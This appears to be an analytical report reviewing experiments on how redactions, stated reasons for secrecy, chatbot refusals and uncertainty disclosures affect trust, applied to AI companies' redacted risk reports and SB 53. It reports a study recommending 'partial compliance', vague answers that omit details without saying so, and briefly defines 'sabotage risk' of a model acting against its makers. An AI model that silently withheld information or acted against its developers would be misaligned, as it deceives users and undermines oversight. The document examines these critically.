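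The organisations' actions may be more informative, because acting on a false belief would be expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they consider the weaknesses serious. Britain's centre kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, which fits its claim that the danger is not immediate.

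## Experiments on redactions, refusals and stated reasons for secrecy

Research on conspiracy theories provides the closest test of whether giving a reason for a redaction changes how readers react to it. In *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues gave people government documents about a plane crash, some with black redaction boxes in the text. In one of their two studies, they added an official reason for the redactions.

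### Black boxes in the Flight 800 documents

TWA Flight 800 exploded shortly after leaving New York on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that a mixture of fuel and air had ignited in the fuel tank. According to a popular conspiracy theory, a US Navy missile hit the plane by accident and the government covered it up.

In the first study, in 2014, 2,524 people recruited online read a short article that described both accounts. A control group then read recipes from an old cookbook. The other two groups read three documents that supported the official account: a transcript of radio conversations, a summary of the radar evidence and the investigators' conclusion. For one of these groups, the researchers added black boxes that looked like redactions but covered only blank parts of the pages, so both groups saw the same words.

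Everyone then judged how likely five statements were to be true, such as the claim that a US missile shot down the plane. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 6, with 6 indicating the strongest belief in the conspiracy theory, and averaged the five scores.

In 2015, Nyhan and colleagues repeated the study with 2,515 new people and one change. People who got the redacted documents first read a note giving the government's supposed reason, which was that the redactions protected details of airline procedures and military operations "that would threaten aviation safety and national security". This was more than a placebic explanation because it named the kind of material the government had supposedly removed.

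| | Study 1 (no reason) | Study 2 (reason given) |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief: recipes | 2.60 | 2.64 |
| Average belief: redacted documents | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| Average belief: unredacted documents | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Effect of the redactions | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Standard error of that effect | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The unredacted documents made people less inclined to believe the conspiracy theory. The black boxes cancelled about 70% of that effect in the first study and about half in the second. The effects were modest on a six-point scale. In the first study, 24% of people who saw black boxes leaned towards the conspiracy theory overall, compared with 18% of those who saw the same text without them.

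People spent as long on the redacted documents as on the unredacted ones, almost five minutes in the first study, so the redactions don't seem to have put them off reading.

The researchers chose a case with no credible evidence of government misconduct, so the boxes made readers' beliefs less accurate. The readers' mistake was understandable, because they could not know that the boxes hid nothing, and real redactions sometimes hide bad news.

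The experiment shows how much a redaction can reduce people's confidence in a sound conclusion. It had no matching case in which the official account was false, so it can't show whether redactions, or reasons for them, help people tell sound accounts from unsound ones.

### Whether the reason helped

The redactions did less damage in the study that gave a reason, but neither study tested whether the reason helped. Nobody in the first study saw a reason, and everyone who saw black boxes in the second study also saw the note. Neither study randomly assigned people to redacted documents with or without the note.

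Comparing the two studies means comparing people recruited more than a year apart. The difference between the effects is also small enough to be due to chance, at 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.08. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.22, which means that giving the reason could have increased the damage from the redactions by more than half or removed it completely.

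Two other details are at most weak evidence that the reason made a difference. The effect of the redactions was smaller in the second study for all five statements, but the same people rated all five, so this is much weaker evidence than five separate results would be. People with redacted documents believed the conspiracy theory significantly less than the control group did only in the second study. Their scores were 0.15 below the control group's, compared with 0.08 in the first study, and the difference between those two gaps is also within the range of chance.

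A proper test would have randomly assigned people within one study to see the reason or not. If the reason's true benefit were 0.05, the researchers would have needed about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With roughly 840 per group, they could have reliably detected only a benefit of about 0.17 or more, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of the redactions.

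Nyhan and colleagues ran the second study to test whether redactions raised suspicion only because nobody had explained them. Even with a plausible official reason, people who saw redactions believed the conspiracy theory more than those who did not. The researchers suggest that future experiments vary the reason, to find out whether redactions cause more suspicion when they seem unjustified or out of proportion to what is missing.

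The wording of this reason may also have made it less effective. People were deciding whether the US military had shot down an airliner, and the reason given was that the documents contained details of military operations. A reader could believe this and still wonder why a report on a mechanical failure needed such details. As in the inference model, a true reason can itself suggest that the withheld information is unfavorable.

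The scale mostly measured beliefs about the crash, not trust in its investigators. The statement closest to trust was that the government had investigated thoroughly and found the true cause. Redactions reduced agreement with it by 0.13 in the first study and 0.10 in the second, but neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level. Redactions raised belief in a cover-up by 0.27 and 0.18, and both increases were statistically significant.

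### People who decline to answer

Other experiments measure how keeping a secret affects trust in the person keeping it. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven such experiments about people who decline to answer personal questions.

In the first experiment, described in Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*, participants compared two possible dates who had filled in a questionnaire about bad behaviour, such as stealing or not telling a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One had given the same answer to all five questions, for example "frequently". The other had given that answer to three questions and ticked "choose not to answer" for two. Almost 80% preferred the person who had answered everything. They did so even when that person admitted to doing all five things frequently, although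 the other person could not have been worse.

Two further experiments tested whether it matters that a person chose to withhold answers. This time the questions were about good behaviour, such as giving blood. Some people had chosen not to answer, while others' answers had been lost through a computer fault. Participants felt somewhat warmer towards those whose answers were lost by accident, but still preferred people with complete questionnaires. John and colleagues conclude that the harsh judgments arise when people choose to hide information.

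These two experiments come close to testing a stated reason, since a computer fault is an innocent explanation for a gap. But that explanation works by showing that nobody chose to hide anything, which a company can seldom say about a redaction. The nearest equivalent is a legal duty, as when a government has classified a test result. A company that cites public safety or trade secrets is explaining why it chose secrecy, and the experiments did not test whether a good motive for that choice helps. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the computer fault was made up.

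In another experiment, participants acted as employers and compared two job applicants. Both applicants were asked for the lowest grade they had ever received in a final exam. One admitted to an F and the other declined to answer. Most participants (89%) chose the applicant who admitted to the F, and they trusted the other applicant less. Leslie John, a researcher at Harvard Business School, says in Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* that participants still guessed the hidden grade was significantly better than an F.

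Participants in this research drew a bad conclusion about the applicant's character, but not about the grade. This suggests that they did not assume the worst about the missing information, although Sah and Read cite the research as a case in which people did. Readers of a redacted risk report might likewise assume that the missing test results were fairly good and still trust the company less for withholding them. A stated reason could then repair trust in the company without changing what readers believe about the model.

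One of the experiments offers a clue about whether people who hide things deserve less trust, which is usually hard to tell. The first player in a game received $5 and could send any amount to a second player. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the second player decided how much to return. First players sent less money to partners who had declined to answer personal questions.

Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette that chance decided which partners declined to answer. If so, those who declined were on average just as trustworthy as those who answered, and the first players' distrust was a mistake. It also cost them money, because they got less back. In real life, however, people choose whether to answer, and those who refuse may well have more to hide.

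The penalty seems to depend on whether people expect an answer. Leslie John contrasts a job application that asks about drugs, where a refusal is obvious, with an interview in which nobody asks. An applicant who doesn't mention drugs in the interview loses no trust, at least in the short run, because the interviewer doesn't notice the omission. Readers of a risk report can likewise see a marked gap but may not notice a silent deletion. The experiments therefore suggest that marking a gap somewhat reduces trust in a company, as admitting to the use of AI does.

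People also misjudge the penalty for withholding information. When participants imagined applying for a job that asked about drug use, 70% thought it was better not to answer than to admit using drugs, but those who played employers preferred the applicant who admitted it. Leslie John suspects that people learn to fear disclosure because they see others' shock at an embarrassing answer, but never see the trust they lose by refusing to answer. If companies make the same mistake, some may redact embarrassing passages that would have harmed them less if published.

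### When secrecy makes information more convincing

Secrecy can also make people more confident. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) propose in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging the quality of information. They tested this in three experiments about US foreign policy.

*How secrecy can distort data* (2013), a news article about the research, gives figures for two of the experiments. In one, 97 people played advisers who read one good and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians, then recommended whether the United States should support them. Some were told that the bad facts had been classified and the good ones were public, and others were told the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 out of 5 when the bad facts were supposedly secret and 3.01 when the good facts were. Participants gave more weight to the facts they thought had been secret.

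In the other experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that argued different sides of a sale of military aircraft. The researchers varied which paper appeared to be a declassified secret. Students rated the Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers as saying that most participants thought the formerly classified paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

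Preferring secret information can be rational. Governments have good reason to protect their best sources, so secret reports may on average be better than public ones. But in this experiment, the same paper gained or lost more than a point depending on the label the researchers assigned. In an article for The New York Times, they write that people inflate the value of such information "simply because it is secret". A label that adds credibility regardless of content does not help readers discriminate between good and bad information. The experiment had only 56 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

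The students could read the whole paper, whereas a redaction hides text, so the heuristic applies most directly to leaked or declassified documents. It could extend to evidence that people only hear about, such as confidential tests that a company says support its conclusion.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on "quasi-secrecy" in foreign policy, in which officials reveal selected secrets, for instance by speaking to the press anonymously. It argues that such hints can increase public support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Officials who hint at good news may therefore gain public confidence that a full account would not justify.

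### Secret military operations

Secrecy lowered approval in three larger survey experiments on foreign policy, but people disliked it more when it served no purpose. In November 2018, Myrick surveyed 1,000 American adults for each experiment (*Why So Secretive?*, 2020). Participants read about two imaginary crises, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war. The US government told the public about its operation in one crisis and kept its operation completely secret in the other. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, read whether the operation had succeeded, and rated it again.

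The third experiment added that military experts agreed secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. The table shows how much secrecy changed approval.

| | Before people knew the outcome | After they knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: secret | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| Experiment 2: secret | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| Experiment 3: secret for no advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 |

Before people knew the outcome, secrecy they were told was pointless lowered approval by about 0.3 points more than secrecy with no such comment. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. As with the Flight 800 documents, this compares separate experiments, and Myrick did not randomly assign people to learn that secrecy was pointless. But it is better evidence than the Flight 800 comparison because the surveys took place in the same month and used the same survey firm.

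Participants evidently cared whether secrecy had a purpose, which is encouraging for supporters of explanations. However, outside experts judged that it had none, and participants had no reason to doubt them. An AI company that gives "public safety" as the reason for a redaction is justifying its own secrecy. The experiment is closer to a case in which an outside reviewer reads the redacted passage and reports that the stated reason doesn't justify withholding it.

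Myrick also did not test the opposite message, in which experts agree that secrecy is essential. That message might add little, because people who learned only that an operation was secret may have already assumed there was a good reason. If so, contradicting that assumption could lower approval more than confirming it would raise it.

Results affected approval far more than secrecy. People rated a successful operation about 1.2 points higher than a failed one, and once they knew the outcome, the drop in approval from ordinary secrecy shrank by half or more. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for openness in foreign policy. Success is a reasonable ground for approving of an operation, but it is poor evidence that secrecy was justified, since the operation might have succeeded in the open too. If people judge AI companies the same way, they may forgive a company that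 hides its safety tests and avoids visible failures only through luck.

### Chatbots that refuse and explain

Researchers studying chatbot refusals have been able to randomly assign the explanation itself. A user who is refused has asked for something specific and gets nothing, while a reader of a redacted report still has most of the text. In both cases, people have to judge the withholding with or without a stated reason.

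An early study by Wester and colleagues (2024) compared styles of refusal. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), users often found brief refusals more frustrating than ones that gave information or suggested an alternative. They also rated the brief ones as less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people. Each person put eight questions to chatbots on sensitive subjects such as privacy and offensive language. The researchers gave them an innocent motive for half of the questions and a harmful one for the other half. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book, or someone looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. Each participant got four full answers and four responses that held something back, one in each of these styles:

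- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- "partial compliance", a vague answer that left out the useful details without saying so.

People preferred full answers whatever their motive, even when they were supposed to be planning harm, so their ratings are a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. According to a later summary in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), refusals with a reason did better than flat refusals.

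However, users liked partial compliance best among the ways of withholding information. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to stay safe without driving users away, but they also say it creates an illusion of compliance. The equivalent in a risk report would be deleting a passage without leaving a visible gap. A company that chose its approach by user satisfaction would have a reason to hide its omissions instead of explaining them.

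Nahar and colleagues come closest to the experiment missing from the Flight 800 research, because they randomly assigned both the refusals and the reasons. They showed 599 people 18 exchanges with a chatbot, in which some answers were correct and others were invented but plausible. Depending on the group, the chatbot never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and the refusals came with or without a reason. The stated reason was that the chatbot had found too little relevant information or that its information conflicted.

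Giving a reason for refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. If redactions work the same way, explanatory footnotes may reassure readers of a report with two redactions but do little to reassure readers of a report with fifty. Readers might be right to respond this way, since frequent redactions could mean that a company redacts too freely.

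People were more satisfied with the invented answers than with refusals in which the chatbot admitted it could not help, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

Nahar and colleagues also asked whether refusing to answer some questions makes a chatbot seem more careful, so that people trust its other answers more. People rated answers from chatbots that refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had prepared the answers in advance, and a refusal elsewhere in the series did not make any particular answer more accurate. But if a real system refused only when it was unsure, people who ignored its refusals would miss useful evidence.

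The chatbots' reasons were about not knowing the answer, whereas a company that redacts a report knows what it is hiding. People may be more forgiving of a chatbot that can't answer than of one that won't. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch, who found that users rated chatbots substantially lower for refusing on ethical grounds than for giving a standard response. That comparison doesn't show whether stating the ethical reason helps, because it doesn't include unexplained refusals.

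### Why secrecy has opposite effects

Blacked-out text made people doubt a sound official account, while a "classified" label raised their opinion of a policy paper. The secret-keeper's identity can't explain the difference by itself, since both experiments involved the US government, but the government's role differed. In the Flight 800 study, it was suspected of killing 230 people, and the missing text might have incriminated it. In the policy experiments, it was an adviser with access to special sources and no obvious reason to mislead participants about a foreign politician. An AI company that publishes a risk report has both roles, because it knows more about its model than anyone else and profits if readers believe the model is safe.

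People's existing suspicions may matter too, although the evidence is weaker than one might expect. Nyhan and colleagues predicted that redactions would have more effect on people inclined to believe in conspiracies, whom they identified by agreement with statements such as "Politics is ultimately a struggle between good and evil." The prediction failed in both studies. Their published estimates imply these effects of the redactions on belief in the conspiracy theory:

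| | Less inclined to believe in conspiracies | More inclined |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (no reason) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Study 2 (reason given) | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The figures are consistent with the idea that an official reason reassures people who are already fairly trusting and has no effect on the rest. If so, companies' explanations would work best on the readers who least need persuading. But the reversal between the two studies is only about one and a half times its standard error, and nobody predicted it, so this is only a hypothesis to test in a new experiment. A general belief in conspiracies also differs from distrust of a particular company, which may be justified.

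The direction of the effect may also depend on whether the secret seems to support the published claim or to qualify it. In the experiments on the secrecy heuristic, the secret was itself the evidence, and participants could see which conclusion it supported. Hints from unnamed officials also suggested good news. But the black boxes were in documents that cleared the government, so a reader might suspect that the missing words contradicted the rest.

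A company can often decide which of these situations its readers are in. Suppose it has run 20 confidential tests, most of them reassuring. If it writes that extensive confidential testing supports its conclusion, the secrecy may make the evidence sound more impressive. If it publishes a table of the results with five rows blacked out, readers may suspect that those rows contain the failures. The table gives readers more information, but publishing it may reduce their trust in the company.

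## Experiments on telling people the limits of an AI system

Researchers can't tell whether readers trust a redacted risk report too much or too little unless they know what the redactions hide. Disclosure of limits (statements about where a system fails or how uncertain its output is) is easier to study, because researchers usually know which of the system's answers are right.

A disclosure can change how much people trust the speaker, how much they believe the claim, and how well their reliance tracks accuracy. It may affect each of these differently. For example, a patient whose doctor admits doubt about a diagnosis may find the doctor more honest and the diagnosis less certain, but still not know whether to accept the treatment.

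### A skin-cancer program that showed its weaknesses

In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues ran an online experiment with 418 British adults, who didn't need medical training to take part. Each person saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's assessment. The assessment included scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how familiar the image was to the AI, along with a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

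Everyone first learned how accurate the system was overall. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- examples of confident predictions
- examples of unconfident predictions
- one confident and one unconfident example
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

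The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed on them. For every case, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100. After the last case, they answered 30 questions about their trust in the system as a whole.

People who saw the demonstration of the AI's weaknesses trusted its predictions more than people who saw no examples (about 73 points versus 67). The gap was still about 6 points after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to trust AI, their prior knowledge and a few other differences. On the questionnaire about the whole system, the same adjustments reduced the gap from 7 points to 4, and it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers therefore report an effect on case-by-case judgments but not on overall trust.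 However, gaps of 6 and 4 points are close enough that the demonstration may have affected both kinds of trust about equally.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from disclosing limits. The group that saw the demonstration had also seen two example predictions, which the comparison group had not. A fairer comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of examples but no demonstration. Their trust in the predictions was only about 2 points lower, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no detectable difference either.

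### What the calibration scores measure

Ventura and colleagues scored calibration by measuring how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's actual performance. They used six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and several figures for the cases each person saw. Those figures included accuracy (the share of predictions that were right), precision (the share of melanoma warnings that were right) and recall (the share of real melanomas that the AI caught). A trust rating of 70 could be too high by one benchmark and too low by another. Recall is the most relevant benchmark for someone who mainly fears a missed cancer.

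The table shows the share of variation between people that the sets of cases and the introductions accounted for. The calibration figures are averages across the six benchmarks.

| | Ratings: cases | Ratings: introduction | Calibration: cases | Calibration: introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust in the system | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust during the task | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
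| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw influenced them far more than anything they read beforehand. The calibration figures seem to support this, since the cases account for about 31% of the variation and the introduction for about 3%. But most of the benchmarks differ between sets of cases, so the cases can change the calibration score even if they have no effect on people. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, whichever cases they see. If the AI is right on 70% of one set and 50% of another, their trust matches its accuracy on the first set and is 20 points too high on the second. The cases would then account for all the variation in calibration without having changed anyone's trust.

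Something like this evidently happened with overall trust. The cases accounted for almost none of the variation in people's ratings but 12.4% of the variation in calibration. The ratings are a better guide to what influenced people. For trust during the task, the cases (6.4% of the variation in ratings) and the introduction (5.4%) mattered about equally.

The measures have other weaknesses:

- The questionnaire on overall trust uses a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. An average of 0.73 is not a belief that the AI is right 73% of the time, so its distance from the AI's accuracy has no clear meaning.
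- The 0-to-100 rating of trust has a similar problem. Estimated accuracy is the only one of the three measures in the same units as the truth.
- People hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy when they rated a case. The correlations between the three ratings were between 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.
- A person who gave every prediction 70 points would look perfectly calibrated on a set that was 70% accurate, without being able to pick out a single wrong prediction. The scores therefore do not measure discrimination.
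- Nobody had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment did not test reliance.

Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve with practice and found no evidence that it did. This result is weak because their statistical models of calibration over time did not produce reliable estimates. Participants also had little chance to learn, since only the researchers knew the true diagnoses.

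### Language models that say they are unsure

Later research on chatbots builds on an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got half of the questions right. For some of them, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

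The first-person hedge made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to agree with them, and they got more questions right. Further analysis suggested that they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although they still followed some. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so an answer with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without. If an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time, someone who simply rejects them will also be right half the time. People who did better must have used something else, such as their own knowledge or other sources, which the researchers allowed them to consult. The hedge seems to have helped by prompting people to look beyond the AI's answer.

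A hedge can be more useful if it appears when the AI is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people and three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers. These roughly measure its confidence, but users normally don't see them. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

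The researchers measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect judgment scores 100%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. On multiple-choice questions, these people also overestimated how often the models were right.

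Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, the measure of this ability, was 54% with long explanations and 57% when people saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." A company that expands a two-word footnote into a long paragraph could gain trust in the same way, even if the paragraph adds no useful information.

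Steyvers and colleagues then examined what happens when the wording matches the model's confidence, so that "not sure" appears only when its internal confidence is low. Both calibration and discrimination improved. However, participants had seen a mixture of wordings, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence, so no participant used a chatbot that behaved this way throughout. People who used such a chatbot for weeks might learn to take its expressions of doubt more seriously, or might stop noticing them.

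In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI better but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is unreliable helps only if a person can find a better one or put off the decision.

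### Warnings that never change

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is the same for every answer, so it cannot show which ones are wrong. It could still help if it led people to check the answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a fixed disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful, in an experiment with 400 people. One highlighted the words about which the model was least certain, and the other gave advice that implied an answer without stating it. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. Comparing the two answers shows whether people changed their answer after seeing the advice. Agreement alone doesn't show this, because a person who agrees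 with the AI may have reached the same answer anyway.

The changes reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. People also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the AI than after making the right choice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the logic questions, possibly because a person can check a logical argument by rereading it but cannot count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, a warning works best when people can check the AI's advice.

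*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. One participant wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limits. Disclaimers may well have this effect, but the study is weak evidence for it. The 52 participants rated short passages of advice, but the study did not measure whether they trusted accurate passages more than inaccurate ones. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. They reported nearly as much influence when there was no disclaimer (an average of 3.12 out of 5) as when there was one at the top (3.26), so these ratings are a poor measure of its effect.

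Giving people information they can check seems more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review of how people use AI advice, describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when the cited sources give an answer little support, which may mislead people who take a citation as proof without opening it.

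### Numbers with a margin of error

Research outside AI measures trust in the speaker separately from belief in the claim. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which a total of 4,249 people read statistics on subjects such as unemployment, climate change and migration. One text put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Some people saw only this figure, and others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

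The table combines the four experiments and shows how each way of expressing uncertainty changed people's answers, compared with no mention of uncertainty. Changes are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally differ. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| | Range of numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
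| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Both kinds of disclosure reduced trust in the number more than trust in the people who produced it. This is roughly how a careful reader should respond, since a margin of error makes a figure less exact but doesn't make the statistician less honest. The range lowered trust much less than the words did, perhaps because it limits how wrong the number could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess the limit. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with 10,519 people and statistics about COVID-19. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

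People responded less well to the amount of uncertainty. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range and changed the words to match. Readers did not see the number as measurably more uncertain with a wide range than with a narrow one. They trusted the number slightly more when the uncertainty was small, but doubling the uncertainty made no detectable difference. Readers may not know whether a range is wide without something to compare it with. Telling people that an AI company's risk estimate is uncertain could likewise lower their trust in good and bad estimates by similar amounts.

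The researchers also tested a range in a real news story on the BBC website, which reported that British unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers were also told that the true figure could be between 3.7% and 4.1%. Of the 1,531 participants, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but did not trust it or the statisticians measurably less. The range included the earlier figure of 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all, but the survey did not test whether readers noticed this.

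Trust in a source has at least two parts, because a speaker can seem honest but incompetent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. Across several studies, between 25% and 49% of people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. The average effect on trust can therefore be close to zero even when people react in opposite ways.

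### Vaccines with drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages about a vaccine with open ones that described either its good or its bad features, using more than 13,000 American and Danish participants. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

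This finding is evidence against the simple view that honesty about bad news reduces trust in the speaker, a view that Hyde's account of the transparency paradox might seem to support. But the bad news was about the vaccine, not the health authority's own conduct. An AI company that admits a serious fault in its model also admits a fault in its own work, so it may get less credit for honesty than a health authority would.

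The fall in acceptance is harder to judge, because willingness to be vaccinated doesn't measure how accurate people's beliefs were. But Petersen and colleagues show that belief in the claim and trust in the speaker can move in opposite directions.

According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers in a British trial from April 2021 rewrote a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines to set out the benefits, risks and uncertainties. People found the balanced version no less trustworthy overall, and those with a neutral or negative opinion of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. If readers who distrust AI companies react similarly, a balanced risk report could reach some people whom a reassuring one would not.

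Openness about uncertainty can also mislead when the uncertainty is exaggerated. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one stressing that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the health authority less.

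Research on vaccines and autism is fairly clear, so the new text moved beliefs about vaccines away from the evidence. The loss of trust in the authority may have been more reasonable, because the text misrepresented what scientists know. A company could make the opposite error by describing a well-documented danger as uncertain. In both cases, readers need to know whether the stated doubt matches the evidence, and they usually cannot tell from the statement alone.

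### Why a reason for secrecy is harder to use

People can often work out what to do from a disclosed limit. If a clinic learns that blurred photographs can mislead a skin-cancer program, it can take sharper ones. A person who reads that a chatbot is unsure can look up the answer, and an economist who sees a wide margin of error can wait for next month's figures. By contrast, a reader who learns that a company removed a page for public safety knows why the page is missing, but not which uses of the model to avoid or which conclusion to doubt.

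The findings on reliance are therefore the least likely to carry over to redactions. Disclosure improved people's decisions on the medical and logic questions, where they had some other way to work out the answer. Matching an AI's wording to its confidence helped people judge its answers because the wording varied with the chance of error. A label such as "public safety" may not vary in that way.

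The findings on trust in the speaker may carry over better, since giving a reason for secrecy, like admitting a weakness, can make a company seem more honest. But Petersen and colleagues' open messages told people what the drawbacks were, while a company that explains a redaction says why it withheld something without revealing what it withheld. Readers might respond to that explanation as people did to the open messages, or as they did to vague reassurance.

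A company's explanation for withholding material can also disclose a limit if it describes how that material bears on the company's conclusion. For example, if a university learned that missing results on toxin design pointed towards higher risk, it could keep the model out of its biology laboratories until it had seen more evidence.

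## What AI companies withhold, the reasons they give and whether the reasons held up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years.

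The developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a short label may be enough if anything longer would help an attacker. The law doesn't require the developer to say whether the missing passage supports its conclusion. The duty applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it may not cover a report written under the company's own policy.

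The five-year rule makes it easier to expose a false reason, because the hidden text should still exist if a court or the state's attorney general asks for it. Until then, the developer doesn't have to send it to anyone.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that focused on giving officials access, though the state later rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. Under the bill as passed, developers could publish their safety plans with "appropriate redactions", but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives officials more than the public. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full reports on a model's risks, except for anything that national security law forbids them to share. They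 can remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish, and the code doesn't ask them to tell the public why. California's law does require companies to give the public a reason, but no official has to check it.

### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic's risk reports are the best place to compare stated reasons with withheld text, because the company let outsiders read full versions and publish their opinions of what was withheld. Anthropic (2025) finished the first report, a pilot, in October 2025, before the California law took effect. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its makers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

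A note at the front gave two grounds for redacting text. Publishing it would either make misuse more likely or reveal commercially sensitive details without enough public benefit to justify revealing them. The second ground requires judging how much the public would gain from the text, and Anthropic has an interest in thinking that the gain is small.

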